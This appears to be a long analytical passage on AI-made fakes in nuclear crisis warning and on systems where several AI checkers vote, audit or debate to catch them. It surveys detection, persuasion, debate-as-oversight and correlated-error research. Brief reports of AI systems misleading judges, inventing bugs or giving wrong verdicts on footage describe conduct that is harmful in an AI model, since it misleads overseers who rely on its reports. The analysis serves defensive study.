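There is less evidence that AI can make different kinds of fakes consistent with one another. An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *The Next Battlefield Is Perception, Not Territory*, argues that manipulated inputs can gradually make analysts certain if they fit together and fit what the analysts already assume. This is plausible, but there seems to be no published experiment in which AI produced a forged order and a matching satellite picture and intercept that together fooled professionals.

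Each additional fake strengthens the forgers' story but also gives analysts something else to catch. If analysts had a one-in-five chance of catching each of four fakes in time, and the chances were independent, they would catch at least one 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). The forgers must also match facts they may not know, such as which launchers were under repair that week or what South's classified sensors had recorded.

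### Whether the fakes reach the people who decide

Fakes on social media can reach leaders and their advisers within minutes, but a forged video can't make a missile warning system's infrared satellites detect a hot engine or its radars show a track. To do either, an adversary would need the much harder methods described in the previous section.

The most serious weakness in the speed argument is that decisions with deadlines of a few minutes, set by a missile's flight time, rely mainly on sensors that fakes circulated in public largely cannot reach. News, pictures and rumours are easy to fake, but they mostly inform decisions that allow hours or days, such as whether to raise an alert level, move bombers or issue a threat. Chaudhry and Klein's scenario combines a fake video, which would normally inform one of these slower decisions, with the deadline of a missile attack.

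Public fakes could make a sensor fault more dangerous without touching the sensor, because officers are more likely to believe an ambiguous warning when they already expect an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a particular sensor reading is 100 times as likely during an attack as when there is none. If officers had put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100,000, the reading should raise their estimate to about 1 in 1,000. If fake mobilisation reports had already raised it to 1 in 100, the same reading should bring it to about 50 per cent.

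### How well people detect fakes

Shykula and colleagues asked an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, to sort short clips into real and fake over 232 sessions. The volunteers caught only 52.6 per cent of the fakes from newer generators. They caught 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of the fakes in two existing collections, which suggests that the newer generators, rather than carelessness, explain the drop. On the hardest generator, which animates a still frame from a genuine video, they caught 25.2 per cent, about the same as the 24.0 per cent of real clips they wrongly called fake.

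A verdict from such a viewer is weak evidence. If an official thinks a clip is equally likely to be real or fake, a viewer's verdict of "real" should raise the official's estimate that it is real from 50 to only 62 per cent, and a verdict of "fake" should raise the estimate that it is fake to 69 per cent.

Other experiments give somewhat better results. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people identified 72 per cent of deepfake videos and 79 per cent of real ones, but they were equally confident about both. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), only 24 people judged whether a speaker was the person named, and they identified 73 per cent of the fakes. Still pictures of faces seem to be harder to judge. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of such pictures, and in many of them untrained people did little better than chance.

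The results for speech are the most relevant to a forged intercept. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports that 1,768 people had a median accuracy of around 67 per cent at telling real speech from fake, or 72 per cent among those who rated themselves experts in information technology. Participants were worse at recognising real recordings than at spotting most kinds of fake, the opposite of the pattern for video. This would help an adversary who wanted officials to reject a genuine recording.

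Most of these tests used material made or selected by researchers, and the clips in *DF26* lasted five seconds and had no sound. An intelligence analyst would have more context, more training and usually more than one clip. None of the experiments put military officers under a deadline. The experiments are good evidence that people can't reliably spot a fake by looking or listening, but an officer with access to other sources doesn't have to rely on looking and listening alone.

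### How well software detects fakes

Automated detectors are fast enough for almost any deadline, but they often fail on fakes unlike the ones they were trained on. Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors on their clips, scoring each by how often it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The best detector scored 69.7 per cent, and another fell from 94.3 per cent on an older collection to 49.8 per cent on the new one.

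Two projects tested detectors on material from outside the laboratory. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, mostly on social media. For *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used 232 images and 173 videos from a database of mainly American political deepfakes, which also includes some genuine items. The table shows the share of items each method labelled correctly.

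| Method | Images | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best commercial tools, December 2024 (Chandra and colleagues) | 82% | 89% | 78% |
| Best commercial tools, September 2025 (Lin and colleagues) | 93.5% | not tested | 77.3% |
| GPT-5, a general-purpose model (Lin and colleagues) | 84.6% | not tested | 68.8% |
| Calling everything fake (Lin and colleagues) | 86.2% | not tested | 81.5% |

The last row gives reason to treat the others with caution. Most of the political items were fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would have beaten all three commercial video tools. The 2024 audio result probably overstates the detectors' accuracy too. When Chandra and colleagues could not trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed, so the answer key depended partly on the detectors' own judgements.

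These figures also go out of date quickly, sometimes because detection improves. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) improved the tuning of a simple detector that had done badly on the 2024 material. Its accuracy rose by 18 points to 81 per cent, almost level with the best commercial image tool. Software can also detect fakes that people miss. The generator that fooled volunteers most often in *DF26* was one of the easier ones for several detectors to catch.

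A general chatbot is a poor tool for checking footage. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, many X users asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, whether footage was real. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) reports that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab analyzed roughly 130,000 Grok posts and found inconsistent and incorrect verdicts on AI-generated footage of the war.

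### Checking takes longer than looking

Chandra and colleagues' labelling team searched for the original version of each item, judged whether its source was trustworthy and read what other fact-checkers had written before looking for signs of manipulation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts working this way are right at least 90 per cent of the time, which is better than any detector they tested. They base this on a second check of about a tenth of the items, in which the team leader disagreed with the first label less than 10 per cent of the time. This is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because two people can agree and both be wrong.

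That is the best objection to the claim that people can't refute fakes. People are bad at spotting fakes by eye but fairly good at tracing them, though tracing takes longer. The volunteers in *DF26* typically took six to nine seconds to judge a clip. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long a proper check takes under pressure, so the size of *R*, which matters most to the speed argument, is an assumption.

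Recent wartime fakes show roughly how long checking can take. Fact-checkers took about a day to correct the Netanyahu rumour, and the Financial Times took up to about five days to expose the fake radar picture. Both would have been far too slow for South's leaders in the scenario. But that is how long outsiders took to publish their findings, and outsiders can't send a drone to look at a missile garrison. A government with good sensors of its own might have an answer within the hour, while one that had to wait for a satellite pass or an ally's help might take longer.

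### Whether leaders would act on them

AI might also shorten *B*, the time it takes to convince someone, by arguing for a false claim as well as fabricating evidence for it. The strongest study of AI persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford that appeared in June 2026 and has since been revised. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again.

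The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had helped choose the topics, had been paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, each participant decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation per participant by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

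The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and message length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell when their partner was giving them false information.

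None of this shows that AI could talk a trained officer into believing in an attack. The participants were paid online volunteers giving opinions on policy, with no duty to check anything. An early-warning officer works from sensor data and a checklist, on closed lines. Whether a missile is in flight is a question of fact that another instrument can help answer. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, longer than some missile warnings allow. The findings apply better to an adviser, legislator or journalist who spends a tense week arguing online with accounts that may be automated. Even there, Hackenburg and colleagues caution that persuasive AI still has to get past the checks that control access to its targets.

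Evidence about how military crews behave is thinner and mixed. In June 1980, American officers followed their checklists even though they doubted the warning. But Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Coda Story that when an erroneous preliminary launch command went out to Russia's missile forces, only one division command post carried out its instructions. The others decided it had to be a mistake, because they expected a real attack to follow a period of rising tension. The reasoning that protects crews in quiet times would therefore fail during a crisis, when a deceiver would be most likely to try.

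Those were crews responding to orders and alerts. A president or prime minister has more freedom to wait, and good reason to wait if enough of the country's weapons would survive an attack. No public record shows a leader ordering a nuclear strike on false information, but there have been too few serious false warnings for that to be very reassuring. Leaders who fear losing their weapons have less freedom to wait, and South's leaders in the scenario believed they were in that position.

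### Whether AI favours the deceiver or the detector

If AI speeds up checking as well as lying, *R* could shrink along with *B*, and the speed argument would be much weaker. RAND analyst Edward Geist discusses this contest between deception and checking in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, and he thinks the deceiver has the advantage. He explained his reasoning to Coda Story shortly before the book came out.

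Geist calls generating deceptive data a "trivial statistical prediction task". A program that has learned what missile launchers look like from above can produce another such picture. The detector has to infer what is really there from data that many different situations could have produced, and some of which an opponent has chosen to mislead. Geist calls this a very difficult problem of reasoning under uncertainty, and says no method guarantees a result accurate enough to be useful. He argues that more sensors and bigger computers won't remove the uncertainty, and that armed forces that add AI to their surveillance will "be lucky to maintain" their current awareness once opponents use AI to deceive them.

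The detection studies partly support this. Detectors that did well on old fakes failed on new ones, so whoever introduces a new generator has an advantage, though it may not last. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on one of the newer generators, its score on clips from Grok's video model, which it had not trained on, rose from 66.5 to 96.8 per cent. But retraining on a different generator lowered its average score. Defenders who don't know what the next fake will look like can't be sure of choosing the right training material, and may find out only after the crisis whether they did.

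Geist's argument is weaker when the detector can gather its own evidence as well as study what it receives. The forger of the mobilisation order has to keep several false reports consistent, while South needs only one clear picture of the garrison to check them. AI could help by picking out the launchers or by comparing the picture with other data faster than a person could. *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), predicts that AI will make early warning faster and better at characterising an attack, but warns that it could draw disastrous conclusions from false information. Geist would answer that camouflage and decoys can fool a second look too. That works best for a state deceiving others about its own territory. A third party trying to start a war between North and South can't place decoys outside a northern garrison without North noticing.

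Uncertainty can also make an attacker more cautious. A state planning to destroy an opponent's missiles in a surprise strike needs to know where all of them are, and it can never be sure of that if deception is easy. This may discourage deliberate first strikes, but it does little to help leaders who already believe they are under attack and have minutes to find out whether they are right.

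## How AIs would check one another

Cross-checking means having two or more AI systems, here called checkers, test the same claim, its sources and the reasoning behind it, then compare their findings. It could get contrary evidence to leaders sooner or keep them from believing a false claim. For nuclear warning, the idea has appeared only in short commentaries, and none of those described below has AI systems question each other's reasoning before a warning reaches a decision-maker.

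### Who has proposed it

The closest proposal for missile warning is one sentence in a blog post. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025), then a policy intern at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, suggests using "multiple AI algorithms trained on different sets of data" to keep bad data from causing mistakes. He doesn't say how anyone would compare the algorithms' outputs or what officers should do if the outputs differed. He also wants decision-makers to be able to check an AI's conclusions against other independent sources, and the warning system to keep working if the AI fails.

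A more developed version concerns slower decisions. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) discusses how governments could learn earlier that a war, a coup or a troop movement is coming. The report is a joint project of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and a security centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. It proposes using several models that come from different developers and differ in their methods and data. One company's model might search public sources for signs of unrest across a region, while a government model studies secret reports on particular groups. An analyst with the right clearances would compare the outputs, treating each as a data point rather than as finished intelligence. Agencies could also test the models and datasets against one another to find the bad ones, or check whether a model would have foreseen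 Pearl Harbor from what analysts knew at the time.

In this plan a person does the cross-checking, and the models don't criticise each other's work. Balakrishnan and colleagues say the models need only be thought-provoking at this stage, not accurate, which is far too low a standard for missile warning. In the plan's last phase a single contractor would build one integrated simulation, which might reduce the models' independence.

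The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) gives a reason for wanting more than one system. In a table-top exercise it describes, policy specialists and AI researchers played national security advisers during a crisis among four fictional countries. The players feared that an adversary had poisoned the data behind their AI tools, and they worried most when policymakers relied on a single system that merged all the data streams. Some proposed going back to the last datasets they trusted, but others asked whether that was technically feasible.

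An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, considers an AI adviser that could offer compelling evidence that a nuclear alert was a false alarm. That AI would be checking a warning system, not another AI. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) recommends that armed forces that rely heavily on AI avoid any single shared vulnerability and require more than one party to commit the force. His safeguards test whether an order is genuine and acceptable, so they might not stop a president who gives a lawful order because of forged evidence.

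Work on warning systems has focused more on combining data than on having checkers test each other. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes Pentagon plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. She also describes software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think that China probably lacks dual phenomenology and report Chinese interest in fusing data from different types of sensor. Fusion can reveal that two sensors contradict each other, but it doesn't provide a separate check on the program that combines their data.

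Scharre and Depp say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the use of AI in US nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. If anyone builds AIs that check one another, they will therefore probably be used first in intelligence analysis, where the forged mobilisation order from the previous section would arrive.

### From evidence to report

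The proposals leave most of the design open. A complete arrangement would need at least six steps:

1. **Separate intake.** Each checker receives the original evidence over its own connection, not another checker's summary, much as officers in 1979 could see sensor data that had bypassed NORAD's computers. Each checker also records a first verdict before it sees anyone else's.
2. **Source validation.** The checkers trace where each item came from, whether anyone altered it, and whether two items that look separate have the same origin.
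3. **Reasoning validation.** The checkers test whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. A genuine photograph of launchers on a road supports "launchers have moved", but says much less about whether they are going to fire.
4. **Exchange of objections.** Each checker reads the others' findings and must answer an objection, accept it or mark it as unresolved. The first verdicts stay on file, so a reader can see who changed position and why.
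5. **Aggregation.** A rule fixed in advance, such as unanimity or majority, turns the verdicts into one output.
6. **Report to a human.** The officer sees the output, the evidence it depends on, any dissent and what observation would settle the matter.

The checkers need at least three possible verdicts: supported, contradicted and unresolved. If they could answer only "true" or "false", they would have to call a claim false whenever its evidence turned out to be forged, which would have been a mistake with the American radar in the Iran war.

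How the officer uses the report also matters. A technical expert in the Institute for Security and Technology exercise pointed out that people can treat an algorithm's output either as an idea to verify or as already verified. Technical participants generally found the first use easier to defend. An officer using a cross-checking system would be strongly tempted to treat its report as already verified, since the system exists to verify things.

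### Voting, auditing and debate

Designers could arrange the middle steps in three main ways. The first is independent voting, in which several checkers assess the claim without communicating and a program counts their verdicts. If each of three checkers is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With five checkers, the figure is 94.2 per cent. Voting improves accuracy much less when the checkers make the same mistakes.

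Voting is fast and simple, but it ignores the checkers' reasons. Suppose one checker finds the old photograph that someone used to make a fake, and two others miss it. A majority vote would accept the fake, even though one checker has proof.

In an auditing arrangement, one AI makes an assessment and another looks for faults in it. The auditor can concentrate on the steps that matter, and a single good objection can be enough to stop a bad report. The adviser described in War on the Rocks is an auditor that looks only for signs that an alert is false. That is useful against a forged attack, but it would help an adversary hide a real one. A balanced system would also need an auditor that looks for reasons to think a dismissed warning was real.

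In adversarial debate, two AIs argue for opposite conclusions before a judge, who can be a person or another AI. Here, they would argue over whether North has ordered its missile brigades to move. Each has an incentive to find the weakest point in the other's case. Debate takes longer than voting. A persuasive debater might also win with a bad argument, and Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments give some reason to worry about this.

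### The forged mobilisation order

In the earlier scenario, forged evidence convinced South's leaders by minute 25 that North was preparing its missiles, and nobody noticed until minute 50 that the shadows in the satellite picture were from last year. Suppose instead that South has checkers running from the start, with access to its archives.

| Evidence | What checkers could find in seconds | What needs a new observation |
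|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation order | Whether its format, names and unit numbers match genuine orders on file | Whether North's general staff issued it |
| Satellite picture | Shadows identical to last year's picture; publication four minutes after the order | Where the launchers are now |
| Radio intercept | Possible signs of synthetic speech; the signal's direction, if receivers recorded it | Whether real units are talking and moving |
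| News reports | Both rely on the satellite picture | Whether anyone near the garrison has seen launchers |

The shadows are the easiest flaw for a machine to catch, because it can compare the picture with every earlier image of the garrison. Checking the timing takes reasoning. Commercial satellite pictures normally take much longer than four minutes to reach the public, so the launchers in this one would have had to leave before the order appeared. But North might have issued the order hours before someone leaked it, so the timing isn't conclusive. The order could pass every test if the forgers had a genuine one to copy. The intercept might pass too, because speech detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar fakes.

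Even these partial findings would lower the estimated probability of a mobilisation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that South's analysts put it at 1 in 100 before seeing any of the evidence, and that each of the four kinds of evidence is five times as likely to appear if the mobilisation is real. An analyst who treats all four as independent multiplies the odds by 5⁴, or 625, and gets a probability of 86 per cent. The checkers would discard the picture and the news reports that depend on it. The order and the intercept multiply the odds by only 25, which gives 20 per cent. If the same forger could easily have made both, they count as roughly one piece of evidence, and the probability falls to about 5 per cent.

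South's leaders could have these results before the analyst's briefing at minute 20, so they might never become convinced that North's missiles would soon be ready to fire. But a frightened government might scatter its launchers over even a 5 per cent chance of that. Someone or something has to check directly that the northern launchers are still in their sheds, because comparing existing documents cannot show it.

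Checkers could still help by requesting that look early. Say South has a drone that needs 40 minutes to photograph the garrison. If officers send it at minute 5, when the checkers first report that the order is unconfirmed, the picture arrives at minute 45, before the deadline at minute 60. If they wait until minute 25, it arrives at minute 65. In this case the system's most valuable output would be a request for a drone flight. South would also have to consider whether North might see the drone as preparation for an attack.

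### Experiments with debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AIs as a way to supervise systems whose work is too complex for humans to check directly. Two AIs take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The method relies on the hypothesis that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

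Irving and colleagues supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can verify the answer to any problem in the class NP if someone provides a short proof. If two perfect players debate in front of the same judge, the judge can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. This works because the players narrow their dispute to a single step, which is all the judge has to check. In practice, debaters are not perfect players, and judges make mistakes even on single steps.

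Their experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small program that could see only six pixels of each picture. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9 per cent of the time when the debaters chose them.

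In the 2024 paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models. Two AIs read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story but could see quotations, which a program had checked against the text. Human judges answered 60 per cent of questions correctly without help and 88 per cent after a debate. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that in this setting it was easier to persuade judges of the truth than of a falsehood.

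Those baselines are easy to beat, because a judge who hasn't read the story can do little more than guess. It is harder for debate to beat a single adviser who has read the story and may be arguing for the wrong answer. Julian Michael and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 with human debaters and similar reading questions. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing one adviser. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a wider set of tests with AI judges. Debate again beat a single adviser who was randomly assigned a side. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but on other tasks the results of that second comparison were mixed.

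*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues, is closer to the problem of a leader who already suspects an attack, because its participants had strong prior beliefs. They judged factual claims about COVID-19, and debate between two AIs improved their accuracy by about 10 per cent overall compared with advice from a single AI. The gain was 15.2 per cent for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7 per cent for sceptics, who most needed to change their minds.

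### How much comes from voting

In another kind of experiment, called multi-agent debate, several AIs answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, with no judge. Yilun Du and colleagues reported in 2023 that this raised accuracy on school maths problems from 77 to 85 per cent. Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues tested whether the gain came from the discussion or just from the larger number of answers. On the same set of problems, a discussion that produced nine answers reached about 83 per cent accuracy. When the model answered nine times without discussion and a program took the most common answer, accuracy was about 88 per cent.

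Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues examined the question more broadly in *Debate or Vote* (2025). Across seven standard language tests, majority voting accounted for most of the gains usually credited to debate. They explain this with a mathematical model in which a round of discussion leaves an AI's expected confidence in the correct answer unchanged. Agents sometimes correct and sometimes mislead each other, and the two effects cancel out on average. Discussion improves accuracy only if something favours the correct answer, such as a reliable way to recognise a good correction.

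Another 2025 review, *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, compared five debate methods on nine tests with four models. The debate methods often failed to beat a single model that reasoned step by step or took the most common of its own repeated answers, even when debate used much more computing power. Debate worked better when it combined different models. Andrea Wynn and colleagues found in the same year that discussion could lower accuracy, because models abandoned correct answers after reading another model's faulty reasoning.

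CEPA, a Washington think tank, published an essay by Amyn Jan, a former Pentagon AI architect, and Mitzi Perdue that describes something similar outside the laboratory. It opens with an imaginary crisis in which several verification streams confirm a ceasefire violation that AI has faked. It then claims that AI agents on an online forum came to treat repeated claims as proven. The essay gives no measurements, and its details are unreliable because it seems to confuse the forum, Moltbook, with OpenClaw, the software that many of the agents ran on. The danger it describes is still a good reason to record each checker's verdict before the checkers exchange objections.

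These results are weaker evidence against cross-checking than they first appear. In most of the voting experiments, every AI saw the same question and could not learn anything new, so discussion could only spread opinions that some of them already held. A checker that finds last year's satellite picture adds a fact that the others can verify. Debate did best when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, as they would if the judge were an officer with no time to read the evidence. But the story in Khan's experiment always contained the answer, whereas South's files do not contain the launchers' current position, so neither side of a debate could supply it.

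### Experiments with auditing

The evidence for auditing comes mainly from other fields. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. On errors that another AI had made naturally, evaluators preferred the model's criticisms to those of human reviewers in 63 per cent of cases. The model also found more bugs than paid reviewers did, but it invented some. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, which is encouraging for systems in which a person makes the final decision. In nuclear warning, though, an imaginary objection to a real warning could waste minutes.

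A test of fact-checking is closer to source validation. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI that splits a long answer into individual claims and uses web searches to check each one. On about 16,000 claims, it agreed with human annotators 72 per cent of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the AI right in 76. The AI also cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators. But the claims were mostly about matters that reliable websites already covered. There would be no web page to confirm a report that missile launchers left a garrison ten minutes ago.

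Whether several AIs do better than one also depends on the task. In December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Tracing four pieces of evidence to their sources is more like the financial task, while judging what they mean together is more like the planning one. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of a task alone. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a second checker may now have fewer mistakes to correct.

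None of the experiments used military evidence, gave a trained officer only minutes to decide, or included an adversary who had studied the system. The results make it plausible that cross-checking would help expose a badly made deception, but they don't measure how accurate it would be in nuclear warning.

### The case for doing it anyway

Speed is the most obvious advantage. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate, because it recognises patterns faster and analyses data more comprehensively than people do, though it also warns of false positives. In the forged-order scenario, making the discovery about the shadows at minute 5 instead of minute 50 would matter even if the checkers found nothing else. Higgins adds that leaders should use the time AI saves to make a better decision rather than a quicker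 one, which is easy to forget in a crisis.

AI checkers can also compare far more material than a shift of analysts can. An analyst who doubts a picture may look through a few earlier ones, while a program can search the whole archive and check whether the picture fits the weather, the angle of the sun and the time of a satellite's pass, all of which a forger would have to get right. This advantage is greatest against a deception assembled from several kinds of public evidence. It is much smaller for a missile warning that depends on a handful of sensors, where dual phenomenology already provides much of the same cross-checking.

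The best reason to have the checkers exchange objections may be that it leaves a record of dissent, since the experiments suggest that voting alone gives much of the gain in accuracy. An officer learns very little from a two-to-one vote, but knows what to ask next if the report says that two checkers accept the order as genuine and the third has found that its unit numbers are out of date. Some players in the Institute for Security and Technology exercise worried that leaders have learned how much to doubt human intelligence but not how much to doubt an algorithm. *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (Calabria, 2026) argues that better AI will make decision-makers overconfident in a crisis, partly because a system that makes fewer routine errors can mislead more convincingly. A written objection gives them something specific to doubt. It can help only if the officer has time to read it and the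 authority to act on it, and even good evidence against the warning was not enough to end the June 1980 alert quickly.

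## Whether the checkers would fail independently

In the previous section, majority voting among three checkers raised accuracy from 80 to 89.6 per cent. That calculation assumes that their errors are unrelated. If the three always made the same mistakes, the panel would be no more accurate than any one of them.

A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly separate systems fail for the same reason. In November 1979, the displays at three command posts agreed only because one test scenario had reached them all. Three AIs could also agree on a wrong answer because of a shared cause, which might be harder to notice because the AIs could come from different companies and explain their verdicts in different words.

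### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two checkers each wrongly confirm an attack with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, both err with probability *p*². For example, if each errs 10 per cent of the time, both err at once 1 per cent of the time.

Statisticians measure how far errors go together with a correlation coefficient, *ρ*, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. It takes the amount by which joint errors exceed *p*² and divides it by the largest excess possible. Two checkers can't both err more often than one of them does, so the largest excess is *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*):

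*ρ* = (P(both err) − *p*²) / *p*(1 − *p*)

Rearranging this gives:

P(both err) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, the probability that both checkers err is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. When the first checker is wrong, the second has a 55 per cent chance of being wrong too.

| Each checker errs | Both err if independent | Both err at *ρ* = 0.2 | Both err at *ρ* = 0.5 |
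|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.21% | 0.51% |

Correlation between checkers' errors increases joint errors by a larger factor when the checkers are more accurate. If two checkers each have a 10 per cent error rate, a correlation of 0.5 makes joint errors five and a half times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. At a 1 per cent error rate, the same correlation makes them about 50 times as common.

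Shared errors can make some kinds of mistake less likely. Suppose an alarm requires both checkers to confirm the attack, and each misses a real attack 10 per cent of the time. Independent checkers would both catch it 81 per cent of the time, while checkers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would both catch it 85.5 per cent of the time. Shared errors raise the risk of whichever mistake requires every checker to be wrong, which under this rule is a false alarm.

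With three or more checkers, the correlation between each pair doesn't determine how often they all fail together. If three checkers each err 10 per cent of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, all three could err together anywhere from 1 to 5.5 per cent of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and argues that people who combine AI models have been measuring the wrong thing. No vote can produce the right answer when every checker is wrong, so the rate at which they all fail together limits how accurate the panel can be.

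A common way to model shared failure, which *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) applies to language models, gives each model a hidden score on each question:

*Z* = √*ρ* · *U* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *ξ*

The model errs if its score falls below a threshold set to match its overall error rate. All the models share *U*, which represents whatever makes the question misleading to all of them, while *ξ* is specific to each model. The correlation between the models' scores, not between their errors, is *ρ*. When *ρ* is large, a single unfavorable value of *U* can make the whole panel err.

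### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

Software engineers faced this question long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

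Knight and Leveson chose a simple anti-missile program that reads radar echoes, decides whether they come from a threat, and signals whether to launch an interceptor. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Every version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

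Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. If they had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. They failed together in 1,255, about ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

The programmers had made similar mistakes without talking to one another. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds. More than one remembered that three points lie on a straight line if they form an angle of zero, but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. Some joint failures involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them all. Knight and Leveson doubted that the specification was to blame, because an earlier experiment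 had exposed its ambiguities. One explanation they suggested was that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had originally said that the result might not extend to other programs, and that voting could still be worthwhile if engineers stopped calculating its reliability as though failures were independent.

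Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models, and asked each combination for a version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs from different companies failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was again a mistake in geometry. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

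Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible trio of programs, the average number of failures per million fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority of three. But much of that improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Nearly a third of the trios still failed, some of them 419 times. Voting can correct a mistake that only one checker makes, but not one that two of the three share.

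### What language models get wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in existing test results. One of its datasets contains the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they picked the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

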